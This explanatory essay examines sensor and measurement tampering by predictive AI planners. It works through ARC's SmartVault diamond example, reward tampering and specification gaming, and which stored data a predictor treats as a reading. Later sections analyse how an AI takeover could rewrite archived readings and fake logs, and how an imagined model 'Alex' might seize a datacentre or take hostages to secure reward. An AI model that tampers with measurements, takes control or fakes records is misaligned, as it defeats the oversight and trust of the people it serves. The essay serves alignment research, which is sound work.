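# Sensor tampering in predictive models, and the question of what counts as a sensor

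## How can tampering with sensors fool a system that plans by prediction?

Sensor tampering is interfering with how sensor data are produced or stored so that the data show a good outcome that hasn't happened. A burglar who feeds old footage to a security monitor is one example. Tampering concerns AI safety researchers because people use measurements to direct many AI systems, and a system that searches widely for ways to score well on a measurement may find ways to change the measurement. This can happen even if nobody built the system to deceive, as long as some of its available actions corrupt the data and score at least as well as the actions that do the job.

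A system that plans by prediction has two parts. The predictor is a trained model that takes a situation and a proposed course of action and predicts the sensor data that will follow. The planner, which may be a separate procedure or itself learned, picks the action whose predicted data look best. If the predictor was trained on camera footage, the planner compares forecasts of footage, whereas a chess program compares the board positions themselves.

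### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, and so trains a predictor. Given the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actuator commands, the predictor outputs the footage that would follow if the vault carried out those commands. People judge predicted videos, another model learns to reproduce their judgements, and a planner searches for the command sequence whose predicted video scores highest. In the example, the planner can try every sequence. A realistic system would use learned shortcuts, but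 Christiano and colleagues expect the difficulty to remain.

The owner judges videos because most of the command sequences are too complex for people to understand. Anyone can follow a plan that shuts a door, but a plan that coordinates thousands of actuators against a skilled thief is much harder to follow. With videos, the owner only has to recognise a good result. Suppose the planner compares two such plans. One traps the thief. The other fixes a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the thief then walks off with the real one.

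| Plan | What happens in the vault | Predicted camera image | Human judgement of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap the thief | The diamond stays on its pedestal | Diamond on its pedestal | Good |
| Put a picture in front of the camera | The thief leaves with the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | Good |

Both forecasts are correct. If the vault carried out the picture plan, the recorded footage would match the prediction frame for frame. Training corrects a predictor only where predicted and recorded data differ, so more training of that sort would change nothing. (This assumes that what the predictor predicts is what the owner means by "the footage", which stored training data may leave open.) Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. A crude predictor that did not account for the picture would forecast an empty pedestal, and the planner would drop the plan. The planner makes the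 wrong choice because it ranks plans by their predicted images, when the owner wanted the diamond itself.

The two plans tie in the table, but in practice the picture may well score higher, because a trap sometimes fails and the picture always shows the diamond in place. Christiano makes the general point in *My research methodology* that a fiction staged for the cameras can look much better than any achievable future, so the search favours the fiction.

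### What the predictor represents, and how to get it out

To predict a steady image of the diamond as the thief lifts it, the predictor must account for the picture over the lens. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. They model how this might work as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Some variables might represent large facts (whether the diamond is in the room) and others tiny ones (the voltage on a wire). The model fixes the variables for the footage so far and the proposed commands, calculates the probabilities of all the others' values, and uses these to predict the footage to come. If it predicts an image of a diamond because something will cover the lens, that calculation must include the covered lens somewhere.

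Real networks are messier, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, and a network could get some forecasts right by a shortcut, for instance because footage of this room nearly always contains a diamond. A single correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the theft at all. The report doesn't formally define knowledge, but one of its informal criteria is that some feature of the computation varies reliably with the fact in question, and that this correlation explains why the model predicts well. A predictor comes much closer to meeting this criterion if it forecasts an intact diamond when a picture covers the lens and an empty pedestal when nothing covers it.

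Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world, beyond what the sensors show. With a solution, the owner would not need to understand the vault's plans. The owner would ask whether the diamond would still be on the pedestal after a plan was carried out, and would reject the plan if the model honestly answered "no", regardless of how the plan fooled the sensors.

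A natural first attempt is to add a second output to the predictor, a reporter, which draws on the same internal calculation and answers questions in words. People train it on simple situations in which they are certain what happened, and hope that it goes on answering correctly in complicated ones. Unfortunately two quite different reporters would pass such training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that hold the diamond and works out whether a person would describe them as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country.
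- The human simulator takes only the footage and the commands, and calculates what a person would conclude from them.

For the picture plan, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is on its pedestal. The two give the same answers in the simple situations, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. The data may even favour the simulator, because it reproduces any mistakes the human labellers made. The simulator doesn't help the owner, because its answers contain only what a person would have inferred anyway.

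The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a case in which the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second at the first attempt and halving the time at each attempt after that, until at the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. Hardly anything in the vault differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator gives very similar answers about both. The human simulator's answer changes abruptly, from a missing diamond in each of the first nine attempts to a safe one in the tenth.

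### Broken sensors, outside attackers and bad targets

A camera can mislead without tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists sensory error separately from wireheading, in which an agent hijacks the channel that delivers its reward (the score that training pushes it to raise). The distinction matters because a fault isn't biased toward making things look good. A failed photodetector will usually produce noise or darkness, and would show an intact diamond only by chance. Christiano and colleagues list several ways in which footage of people living normal lives might mislead. For example, the data may come from somewhere other than the camera, or the people may be trained actors. They observe that such scenes go on looking normal only because someone does extra work to keep them that way.

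A planner can exploit a sensor fault. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving after it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. Although the bug is an ordinary defect, exploiting it is tampering, and a planner that searches widely enough can make a one-in-a-million malfunction happen regularly.

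A thief who tapes a picture over the camera lens deceives the owner as thoroughly as a tampering plan by the vault's AI would. The images are the same, but the remedy differs, because training the AI not to tamper doesn't stop thieves. One way to catch a tampering plan is to check whether a botched version of it would leave signs of interference. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, point out that such signs are also likely when the AI is defending the measurements against somebody else's attack, so the check cannot distinguish a successful defence from successful tampering. The two kinds of tampering can also be mixed, as when a planner might leave a door unlocked because the thief who comes through it will tape a picture over the lens.

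A system can also go wrong when every sensor reading is true, because its owner chose the wrong target. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Suppose the owner rewards the vault for every hour the diamond spends on its pedestal, and the vault seals itself so that nobody, including the owner, can ever get in.

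Everitt and colleagues give the most exact account of where tampering begins. They write an observation as O(S; Θ), where S represents the features of the world that matter to the task and Θ represents whatever determines how those features become a reading. The designer expects Θ to vary somewhat, for example when a robot turns its head. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ outside the intended range. In their toy world, an agent that should push diamonds into a goal area can instead add fake diamonds to its own view. The fake diamonds follow the agent wherever it goes, like pictures taped to the lens.

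They have a good reason for tying the definition to task-relevant features. Relative to the complete state of the world, a camera with a picture in front of it still works normally, because it shows whatever is in front of it. The picture counts as tampering only because the designer meant the camera to show something about the diamond. Inspecting the hardware can't establish whether there was tampering without some account of that intention.

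### Do the categories hold up?

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research use the term "measurement tampering" for the same failure, where the measurements can be tests or audits as well as physical sensors. They avoided the word "sensor" on Christiano's advice, because it gave people too narrow a picture of the problem. They acknowledge in their glossary that the same event can be specification gaming or reward tampering, depending on how the reward is defined. If the developers define it as "+1 for the appearance of a diamond in the vault", a faked appearance is specification gaming, because it satisfies the definition. If they define it as "+1 for a diamond in the vault", the same fake is reward tampering, because the system receives a high reward when the reward as defined is low.

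Other authors define these terms differently. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, reserve "reward tampering" for a system that modifies its reward function or the process that calculates rewards, and say that measurement tampering can count as a subset of specification gaming. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. Its example of reward hacking looks much like wireheading by that definition, since it describes a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

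A reviewer commenting on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that announced the Redwood work, complained that the distinctions "felt too slippery". If measurement tampering can be specification gaming, the reviewer asked, how does it differ from gaming in general, and in what sense are the measurements robust? Roger and colleagues partly answer this by restricting the term to measurements robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance. But robustness is a matter of degree, and their own examples can be hard to classify. In one, a rock as hard as a diamond replaces the diamond in a simulated vault, and they count this as tampering with the hardness measurement even though the hardness reading is accurate. The complaint seems right about the labels, but it matters less for the picture plan, which is a failure however these terms are defined.

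### Why a far-fetched counterexample counts

ARC sets an unusual standard by requiring a proposed solution to work in every case that anyone can coherently construct. Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail. The builder then says what reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker names a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The human simulator is one such bad reporter, and it defeats the strategy of training on easy questions even if nobody can say how often it would emerge in practice.

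The breaker's story must describe an unambiguous failure. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is too much of a border case. The story must also be consistent. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a model that simulates the world in full physical detail, then withdraws the example because the computer would have to simulate itself. He goes on to argue that a less extreme version still works.

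One reason for such strictness is that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. Another is that it takes less time to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it usually behaves. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that meets this standard at 25 to 50 per cent. He thought the camera-hacking story itself was pretty likely to come true eventually but "far from certain".

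Someone who has to decide whether to use a particular system next month may reasonably give more weight to the behaviour of real trained models than to an imagined Bayes net, and treat ARC's counterexamples mainly as a list of things to test. A constructed counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters) would find. They also report that people who are optimistic about alignment often expect honest reporting to be easy.

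Search complicates this more relaxed view because a planner considers many plans and keeps the one that scores best. A plan that fools the camera may be very rare and still be the one the vault carries out. But this argument applies only to rare plans. Search doesn't make an improbable kind of predictor more probable, and many of ARC's counterexamples concern the predictor. Christiano answers the charge of unrealism by arguing that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble the simple reasoning in his stories, and that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. Experiments could count against this judgement about how networks will turn out.

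The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made averages a larger part of its work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes efforts to use a model's internal workings to estimate how likely it is to fail catastrophically. It also describes an attempt to turn worst-case instances of that estimation problem into average-case ones.

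## What does a predictor trained on stored sensor data learn to predict?

Training compares the predictor's forecasts only with a file on a server, and that file can differ from what the camera showed. The owner of the vault would probably still describe the predictor as forecasting what the camera will show.

### From the diamond to the training file

The recording chain is the sequence of steps from an event to the file used in training. Light reflects off the diamond and passes through the camera's lens to a chip, which turns it into numbers. The camera's software compresses these into a short video clip, which crosses a network to a server and is written to a disk. Weeks may pass before anyone uses the clip, and in that time staff may correct its timestamp, delete it as a duplicate or replace it with a better copy. The training program then compares the predictor's forecast with whatever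 is on the disk by then, and adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference.

A predictor could treat "the reading" as the data at any point along the chain. Three possibilities matter most for tampering:

- On the camera-output interpretation, a reading is what the camera produced at the time.
- On the first-record interpretation, it is the file as the server first wrote it.
- On the final-record interpretation, it is whatever the dataset ultimately contains, including later edits.

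Attributing one of these interpretations to a network means describing what it would forecast if the camera, the first file and the final dataset differed. The network need not store the interpretation as a definition. The table shows what an accurate predictor would forecast in four situations, assuming it can foresee each of them.

| Situation | Camera-output forecast | First-record forecast | Final-record forecast |
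|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| A thief tapes a picture of the diamond over the lens and takes the diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond |
| A network fault turns the clip black before the server writes it | Diamond | Black | Black |
| An employee later overwrites the stored clip with a test pattern | Diamond | Diamond | Test pattern |

The taped picture works under every interpretation because the thief interferes before the camera produces anything, so even a guarantee that the predictor forecasts the camera's output wouldn't rule it out. The interpretation matters for plans that leave the camera alone. If the predictor forecasts the final record, a plan can score well by changing files long after the theft. Discussing hardened sensors, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the possibility that a successful takeover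 could rewrite the readings too, if a reading is just whatever ends up in a dataset in some datacenter. ARC expects real training to leave open deeper questions than the definition of a sensor.

When nothing goes wrong, the forecasts agree in every pixel, so the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is also identical. No amount of clean footage can settle which interpretation is right. The usual test on unseen footage can't either, because that footage came through the same intact chain. The interpretation is therefore underdetermined, meaning that several answers fit all the evidence equally well.

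### What faults in the chain can reveal

Bayes' rule makes this more exact. To compare two interpretations, take the odds between them before seeing the data and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one interpretation gave to the data divided by the probability that the other gave:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

Each clean clip has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a million of them leave the odds unchanged. In a trained network, the starting odds correspond to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to settle on some ways of fitting the data rather than others. With clean data, inductive bias alone determines what the predictor treats as a reading.

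Now suppose the data includes some faults (the numbers here are illustrative). The company that runs the network announces its maintenance periods in advance, the predictor receives the schedule as part of its input, and clips sent during maintenance usually reach the server black. The dataset contains ten clips from ten separate maintenance periods, all of them black. A predictor that models the file gives each black clip a probability of 0.9. A predictor that models the camera's output expects a well-lit vault and gives each one 0.001, to allow for the lights failing. Each clip therefore favours the file model over the camera model by a factor of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and all ten together favour it by 900^10, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Even if inductive bias had favoured the camera model by a trillion to one, the file model would still be favoured by more than 10^17 to one.

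The calculation works only if the faults are foreseeable. If the predictor had no warning of them, a model of the file would also give each black clip a very low probability, and the ratio would fall towards 1. The faults must also be separate events. If a single outage blackened all ten clips, one failure of the lights could explain the whole run, and the ratio would be nearer 900 than 900^10.

Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, either. Under the usual logarithmic loss, modelling the camera adds 6.8 units of loss on each black clip. Ten such clips in a dataset of a million raise the average loss by about 0.00007. A network might never correct such a small error, or might memorise the ten clips. The huge ratio describes what an ideal reasoner would conclude, and real training will come close to that only if foreseeable faults are common enough that learning them noticeably reduces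 the loss.

The black clips also don't rule out a predictor that forecasts the camera's output except during network maintenance, when it forecasts black. This predictor fits the ten clips as well as a model of the file does, and the two would differ only when a new fault appeared, such as a failing disk that scrambled the colours. It needs another exception for each new kind of fault in the data, so a varied history of faults probably pushes a predictor towards modelling the chain as a whole. But that history can't establish how the predictor would handle a kind of interference that has never occurred.

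The ten black clips also say nothing about the choice between the first record and the final record. They were black when the server wrote them and black when training read them, so both interpretations give them 0.9. Only files that someone altered after writing can separate the two, and the kind of alteration matters:

- If staff replace a black clip with a good copy from the camera's own memory, a final-record predictor that foresees the repair forecasts the vault and a first-record predictor forecasts black. But a camera-output predictor also forecasts the vault, so the repair doesn't distinguish the final record from the camera.
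- If staff relabel a clip with the wrong date or overwrite it with a test pattern, the final record differs from both the camera's output and the first file. Enough foreseeable changes of this sort would single out the final-record interpretation.
- If staff delete a clip, training has nothing to compare a forecast with, and the clip adds nothing to the loss. The gap can still be informative. Suppose they remove every clip that shows a cleaner. A first-record predictor goes on expecting cleaners during the cleaning shift, while a final-record predictor learns that any clip still in the dataset won't show one.

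Ordinary data cleaning can therefore provide evidence for the final-record interpretation without anyone intending to teach the predictor about records. But even a heavily edited dataset leaves part of the question open, because every edit was made before training. The examples fit "the file as it stood at training time" and "the file as it will stand in ten years" equally well, though the two would differ if somebody rewrote the archive later.

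### Output rules in Solomonoff induction

If several interpretations fit the evidence equally well, perhaps the predictor learns the simplest one. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, makes this idea precise. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, the method considers every computer program that prints the data seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight, with each additional bit of length halving the weight.

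To produce data, a program that simulates a world also needs an output rule that picks out some part of that world as the data stream. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the program might print the state of one cell at regular intervals, or whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even. To predict what a particular person will type next, a program might simulate the whole universe from its beginning. The starting conditions may be quite short to write down, but the output rule that locates this person's typing in the simulation is likely to be very complicated.

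Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, turns the output rule into a separate program. A program q generates a universe, written out as a string of bits, and a program s extracts the observations from it. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the pair with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s),

where length means size in bits. The second term is there to rule out a cheat. Write the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, and the resulting string contains every finite sequence of bits, including a complete film of our universe. A very short q can print it. But s then has to state where in the string the film begins, which takes about as many bits as the film itself.

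For more sensible theories, specifying where the observer is takes few bits. Hutter estimates 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets and 33 for one person among seven billion. A model with the Sun at the centre needs a more complicated s to convert its predictions into what astronomers see from Earth, but it is the better theory as long as it saves more bits in q than the conversion adds to s.

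In the vault example, the program q, which covers the building, the network and the server, can be the same under all three interpretations. Only s differs, reading either the signal leaving the camera, the file as it is written, or the contents of the disk when training begins. Hutter's example of an observer is a robot whose camera signal becomes a digital stream, enters a computer and ends up in a growing binary file. Hutter doesn't need to distinguish the signal from the file for his purposes, because they hold the same bits when the chain between them is intact.

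The shortest version of s is hard to guess. A rule that reads the output of a single camera can leave out the server, but when there are ten thousand cameras of different makes, a rule that reads one dataset may well be shorter than one that locates every device.

Faults change the totals. Hutter lets an imperfect theory survive if it comes with a table of corrections, and adds the length of the table to the total. Suppose ten clips in a million are black. A camera-output theory could keep a list of which ten, at a cost of about 178 bits. If reading the file instead of the camera adds fewer than 178 bits to s, the file is the better theory. With a hundred black clips the list grows to roughly 1,470 bits, and the camera-output theory becomes harder to defend unless a short rule can generate the list. (These figures too are only illustrative, and they assume that the rest of the theory handles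 both cases equally well.)

Which program is shortest depends on the programming language, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that changing the language can greatly change the relative weights of two programs. The change in length has a fixed limit across all programs, but that limit can be large. If only a few dozen bits separate the camera from the file, a change of language could reverse their order. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so nobody can run it, and the inductive bias of a neural network has to be determined by experiment. The theory is still useful for showing that a perfect model of the world does not determine the output rule.

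### The "camera" of a language model

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the same idea to language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They use "camera" for any operation that produces a set of data from the world. A language model's camera is the entire procedure that produced its training text. People write text, some of it reaches the internet, a program collects some of that, filters discard part of it, and software cuts the rest into tokens. To predict well, the model needs some account of both the world and this procedure. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as one hypothesis about what such a model is doing. One alternative they list is a loose collection of rules of thumb, which might have no definite camera at all.

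What the model treats as its camera affects its response to ordinary requests, such as a request for an article dated 2050. If the camera is "whatever these websites published before the collection ended", it could not have recorded a real article from 2050, so the article is most likely fiction or misdated. The model will then predict what a person today would write under that date. If the camera is "whatever this kind of collection gathers, whenever it happens", later articles count, and the model may try to forecast real ones.

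Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, by asking it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. However, it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report, dated July, of snow in New York. They conclude that they "weakly believe" the model treated text about the future as fiction. Even that may be too strong, because a model that overlooks snow in July may not be checking dates against any representation of how its training data was produced.

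They suggest two ways to get forecasts of the real future. Developers could train the model on documents in order of date, so that it always predicts documents later than any it has trained on. Or they could attach a date and a web address to every document, then ask the model for a document with a future date from a reliable site. But the attached date is also recorded data, and a model may assign some probability to its being false.

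Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model asked for exceptionally good research might predict what a dangerous AI would write, and they consider removing all AI-written text from the training data. They hope the model would learn that its camera never records such text, even in a world full of AI systems. This works only if the model treats deletions as part of the camera. The vault's owner, by contrast, wants a predictor that ignores what people later do to the files, so no single interpretation suits every use. Hubinger and colleagues also note that their filter could fail, because a powerful AI could persuade people to write what it wanted and the text would pass as human.

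Their strongest demand is that the model should have a fixed, physical conception of its camera, to avoid a problem they call anthropic capture. A model might consider every process that could have produced its data, similar to Solomonoff induction, including a simulation run by some future AI. If the model gives the simulation enough weight, whoever runs it can influence the model's predictions by deciding what happens next in the simulated world. A model that treats its data as coming from particular equipment in the physical world would never predict the output of a simulated copy, because the copy is a different camera.

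*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes why anyone might run such a simulation. Agents inside a simple simulated universe could arrange for its output to match our data, gain weight by predicting accurately, and then change a prediction on which an important decision depended. One objection is that the agents might be unable to control the output. In the Game of Life, for example, the simplest rule for reading out data might sample a cell from the first step, before any agents existed. Christiano replies that the true explanation of our data also needs a complicated output rule, so the agents' universe and its rule need only be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. It is unclear whether any real network would search so widely. Hubinger and colleagues mention that it might never use capacity on simulations that don't improve its training performance.

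They are not confident that training will produce the fixed conception, because a model that considers every possible source of its data may be simpler than one with a built-in restriction to physical sources. Careful prompting can't rule out a simulation, since anything a user describes could also be true inside one. They suggest making the collection procedure as simple as possible, so that the intended camera is simple to specify, but they think confidence would probably require inspecting the model's internals.

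The vault's ambiguity would remain even with a fixed, physical camera, because a signal leaving a chip and a pattern of magnetisation on a disk are both physical. Hubinger and colleagues give "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" as an example of the conception they want, but that description doesn't specify whether it means each page as first published or as later edited.

### The worm and the retinal image

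Philosophers of mind met a similar problem in explaining perception. When a toad sees a worm, light from the worm forms an image on the retina, the optic nerve carries signals to the midbrain, and a group of cells there becomes active. The activity seems to represent the worm, though a worm-shaped image is also on the retina whenever the toad sees one. The distality problem is to explain why the activity represents the distant object rather than something nearer in the chain, such as that image. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson compares several answers.

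The worm and the image both reliably cause the toad's state, so reliable causation alone can't determine which one the state represents. Many philosophers appeal to biological function instead. On the teleological theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A system's function is usually something natural selection favoured it for doing. But the toad's ancestors caught worms by responding to worm-shaped images, so, as Garson points out, their visual system acquired the function of responding to the images as well as to the worms.

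Between two such candidates, Karen Neander chooses the one that the other carries information about. The image on the retina carries information about the worm, but the worm doesn't carry information about the image, so Neander chooses the worm. Peter Schulte objected that this rule can select something too remote. Schulte imagines an insect that turns red when it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so the rule can imply that the toad's perception represents the hidden potassium, whereas Neander wanted perception to represent the visible surfaces of things.

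By Neander's rule, the reading in the vault example represents the diamond, because the file carries information about the camera's output, which carries information about the diamond. This result is appealing, but it doesn't change the predictor's forecasts. The owner needs to know how the predictor behaves when the file no longer carries information about the diamond, and a theory of meaning helps only to the extent that it identifies something that affects this behaviour.

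Fred Dretske's answer, from 1986, comes closer to doing so. Dretske conceded that there is no principled answer for an animal with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. Suppose instead that an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and that either one produces the same internal state. The state can't represent the visual image in particular, because the sound also produces it, and it can't represent the sound in particular, because the image also produces it. On this account, the state represents the snake, which is what the two routes have in common.

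One could object that the state represents "this image or that sound". Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs, such as a smell, so no fixed list of signs stays correct over time. Garson prefers this reply to Schulte's proposal, which applies only to perception through a single sense and simply stipulates that a state represents its least list-like cause. Other philosophers have disputed the details of Dretske's reply. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, nobody has satisfactorily answered the general objection that such theories leave content indeterminate, after some thirty years of work.

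Dretske's argument might encourage the owner to add a scale under the pedestal and a microphone by the door. Modeling the diamond would then help a predictor forecast all the sensors' readings, because the diamond affects them all. But the vault's sensors all send their data to one server, whereas sight and sound reach the animal by separate routes. The vault's readings therefore share both a source, the diamond, and a destination, the dataset. Adding sensors doesn't by itself determine which of the two the predictor's forecasts should follow.

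Training also differs from evolution in what it penalizes. A toad that kept snapping at worm-shaped images with no worms behind them would starve, but a predictor whose forecasts match the files incurs no loss, even if the vault has been empty for a year.

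## Why would a successful takeover leave no evidence in the predicted readings?

A takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people, would give them the stored files along with everything else. ARC, which calls this a robot rebellion, argues in a single sentence that it could ultimately erase any evidence the sensors had recorded. The argument is easier to test in steps:

1. A sensor reading is whatever the dataset finally contains.
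2. A successful takeover gives lasting control of the dataset.
3. Whoever has lasting control of the dataset can rewrite every reading in it, including those from before the takeover.
4. A predictor that foresees a successful takeover will therefore forecast innocuous readings, and its forecast will be correct.

The first premise is the final-record interpretation, which ARC states as a condition. ARC offers the argument as a reason to be wary of relying on hardened sensors, whose value depends on how a predictor applies what it learned to new situations.

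The conclusion is only about the readings. A takeover would leave plenty of other evidence, such as broken doors and people who remember the takeover. ARC finds it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. But the owner of the vault chooses between plans using forecasts of the dataset, which don't include that other evidence.

### A forecast of erasure is enough

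The owner chooses a plan before either the takeover or the cover-up happens, so any time between the two for people to notice comes too late to affect the choice. Suppose that on Monday the planner is comparing plans for Tuesday, and one of them sends machines into the server room at 10:00. The cameras would film the break-in and the server would store the film. On Friday the machines, by then in full control, would replace it with footage of an empty corridor.

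If the planner queries a final-record predictor on Monday for Tuesday's readings, the predictor forecasts the empty corridor, because that is what the file labelled "Tuesday, 10:00" will eventually contain. The forecast already reflects the future alteration, so nobody needs to alter a file before the owner approves the plan.

The label on the file is misleading because, under this interpretation, the reading for 10:00 can still change after 10:00. Economic statistics are similar. A statistical office publishes a first estimate of a quarter's growth and may revise it for years, so a forecaster needs to know whether a client wants the first estimate or the last revision. An event in 2030 can change the last revision of a figure for 2026, but not the first estimate. Similarly, a takeover can't change what the cameras produced, or what the server first wrote, in the minutes before the machines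 controlled them. The machines can cover every lens afterwards, but they can remove the record of their arrival only if later edits count as part of the reading.

None of this requires the predictor to want a takeover. Hubinger and colleagues describe a pure predictor as one that chooses each output because it is the best available prediction, never to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would gain nothing from a takeover and would not be lying about one.

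### Three plans for the vault

Suppose cameras cover the vault, the corridors and the server room, and the owner counts a day's readings as good if they show the diamond on its pedestal and nothing alarming elsewhere. The table uses invented figures to show the chance of good readings that an accurate predictor might assign to each of three plans.

| Plan | Camera-output interpretation | First-record interpretation | Final-record interpretation |
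|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Do nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Take over | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| **Planner's choice** | Guard the vault | Guard the vault | Take over |

Guarding sometimes fails, and the readings then show a theft under every interpretation. Doing nothing works only if no thief comes. The takeover scores 2 per cent in the first two columns because the cameras film the break-in and the server writes the film to disk before the machines control the server. In the last column the takeover scores 99 per cent, four percentage points more than guarding, so the planner switches from guarding the vault to taking over. The planner and the world are the same in all three columns, which differ only in what the predictor treats as a reading.

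The 99 per cent is the chance that the takeover succeeds multiplied by the chance that good-looking footage then replaces the real footage. A failed takeover adds almost nothing to the score, because it leaves people in charge of an archive full of alarming footage. If the takeover had only a 60 per cent chance of success, it would score at most about 60 per cent, and the planner would guard the vault instead. A planner of this kind never chooses a takeover that will probably fail when a more reliable plan is available, although its scoring doesn't penalise takeovers as such.

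The comparison also depends on how hard the guarding is. If a thief is so skilled that the best guarding plan scores 40 per cent, a takeover with a 45 per cent chance of success would rank above it. An owner could rule out that takeover by refusing every plan that scores below 90 per cent, but the takeover in the table would still pass.

### Would a predictor treat readings this way?

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because clean training data fit the other interpretations equally well. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe a similar ambiguity about reward in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. An agent that receives a large reward because something in the world has pleased people may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them. They point out that no observation the agent makes could refute this, and that the conclusion gives it a reason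 to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

A predictor might also be unsure which interpretation is correct, and this could protect the owner. Suppose it gives probability *w* to the final-record interpretation and the rest to the first-record interpretation. Using the figures in the table, the takeover then scores

0.99*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*),

which exceeds 0.95 only if *w* is above about 0.96. A little over 4 per cent of doubt would be enough to keep the planner guarding the vault. This seems to me­rit more weight than the argument usually gets when the job is easy. When guarding scores only 40 per cent, however, *w* has to exceed only about 0.39. And a trained network may not hedge at all, since full commitment to either interpretation costs it nothing on clean data.

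Would it help if the system aimed at human approval, and not at the contents of a file? Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* examines this for an imaginary model called Alex, which a company trains on human ratings and then runs in very many copies. "Maximise reward" could mean several things to Alex, and a sufficiently powerful Alex could satisfy each of them by force:

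- If reward is the number finally recorded in the company's datacentre, the copies could seize the datacentre, edit the number and defend the building.
- If it is a number that particular people enter, they could take those people hostage.
- If it is people's belief that Alex is doing well, they could control everything those people see, including logs and bug reports. This seems more realistic, Cold Takes suggests, given that Alex would have written almost all of the datacentre's code and designed almost all of its hardware.

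Although raters can still change their minds under duress, what a camera has already produced is fixed. The camera-output interpretation therefore blocks this argument, but it doesn't stop a takeover that begins out of view or covers the lenses first.

### Lasting control, and the reason to fake

Anyone with an administrator's password could rewrite a night's files, but if the staff found out and restored them from a backup, the final record would be accurate again. Under the final-record interpretation, an alteration helps a plan only if nobody ever reverses it. A complete takeover avoids the risk of reversal because it also removes the people who would correct the files.

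This makes the second premise close to true by definition. If someone else still had unaltered copies of the readings, and those copies counted as part of the dataset, the takeover would not yet count as successful. Whether any takeover could get that far is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on redundant sensors and on logs that reveal alterations.

Machines that had taken control of the files could fake them, but they would also need a reason to do so. They might ignore the archive or wreck it. If they left the film of the break-in where it was, a final-record predictor would forecast the break-in and the owner could refuse the plan. If a takeover had a 99 per cent chance of success, and the victors then had a 90 per cent chance of faking the files, the plan would score only about 89 per cent, and guarding the vault would score higher.

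A planner that searches widely, though, considers many possible takeover plans, not just the average one. Some of these plans also set up a program that fills the archive with images of empty corridors for as long as the archive exists. Such a plan scores higher than an otherwise identical plan without the program, so the search selects for faking along with the takeover, even if no one gave the planner a motive to fake.

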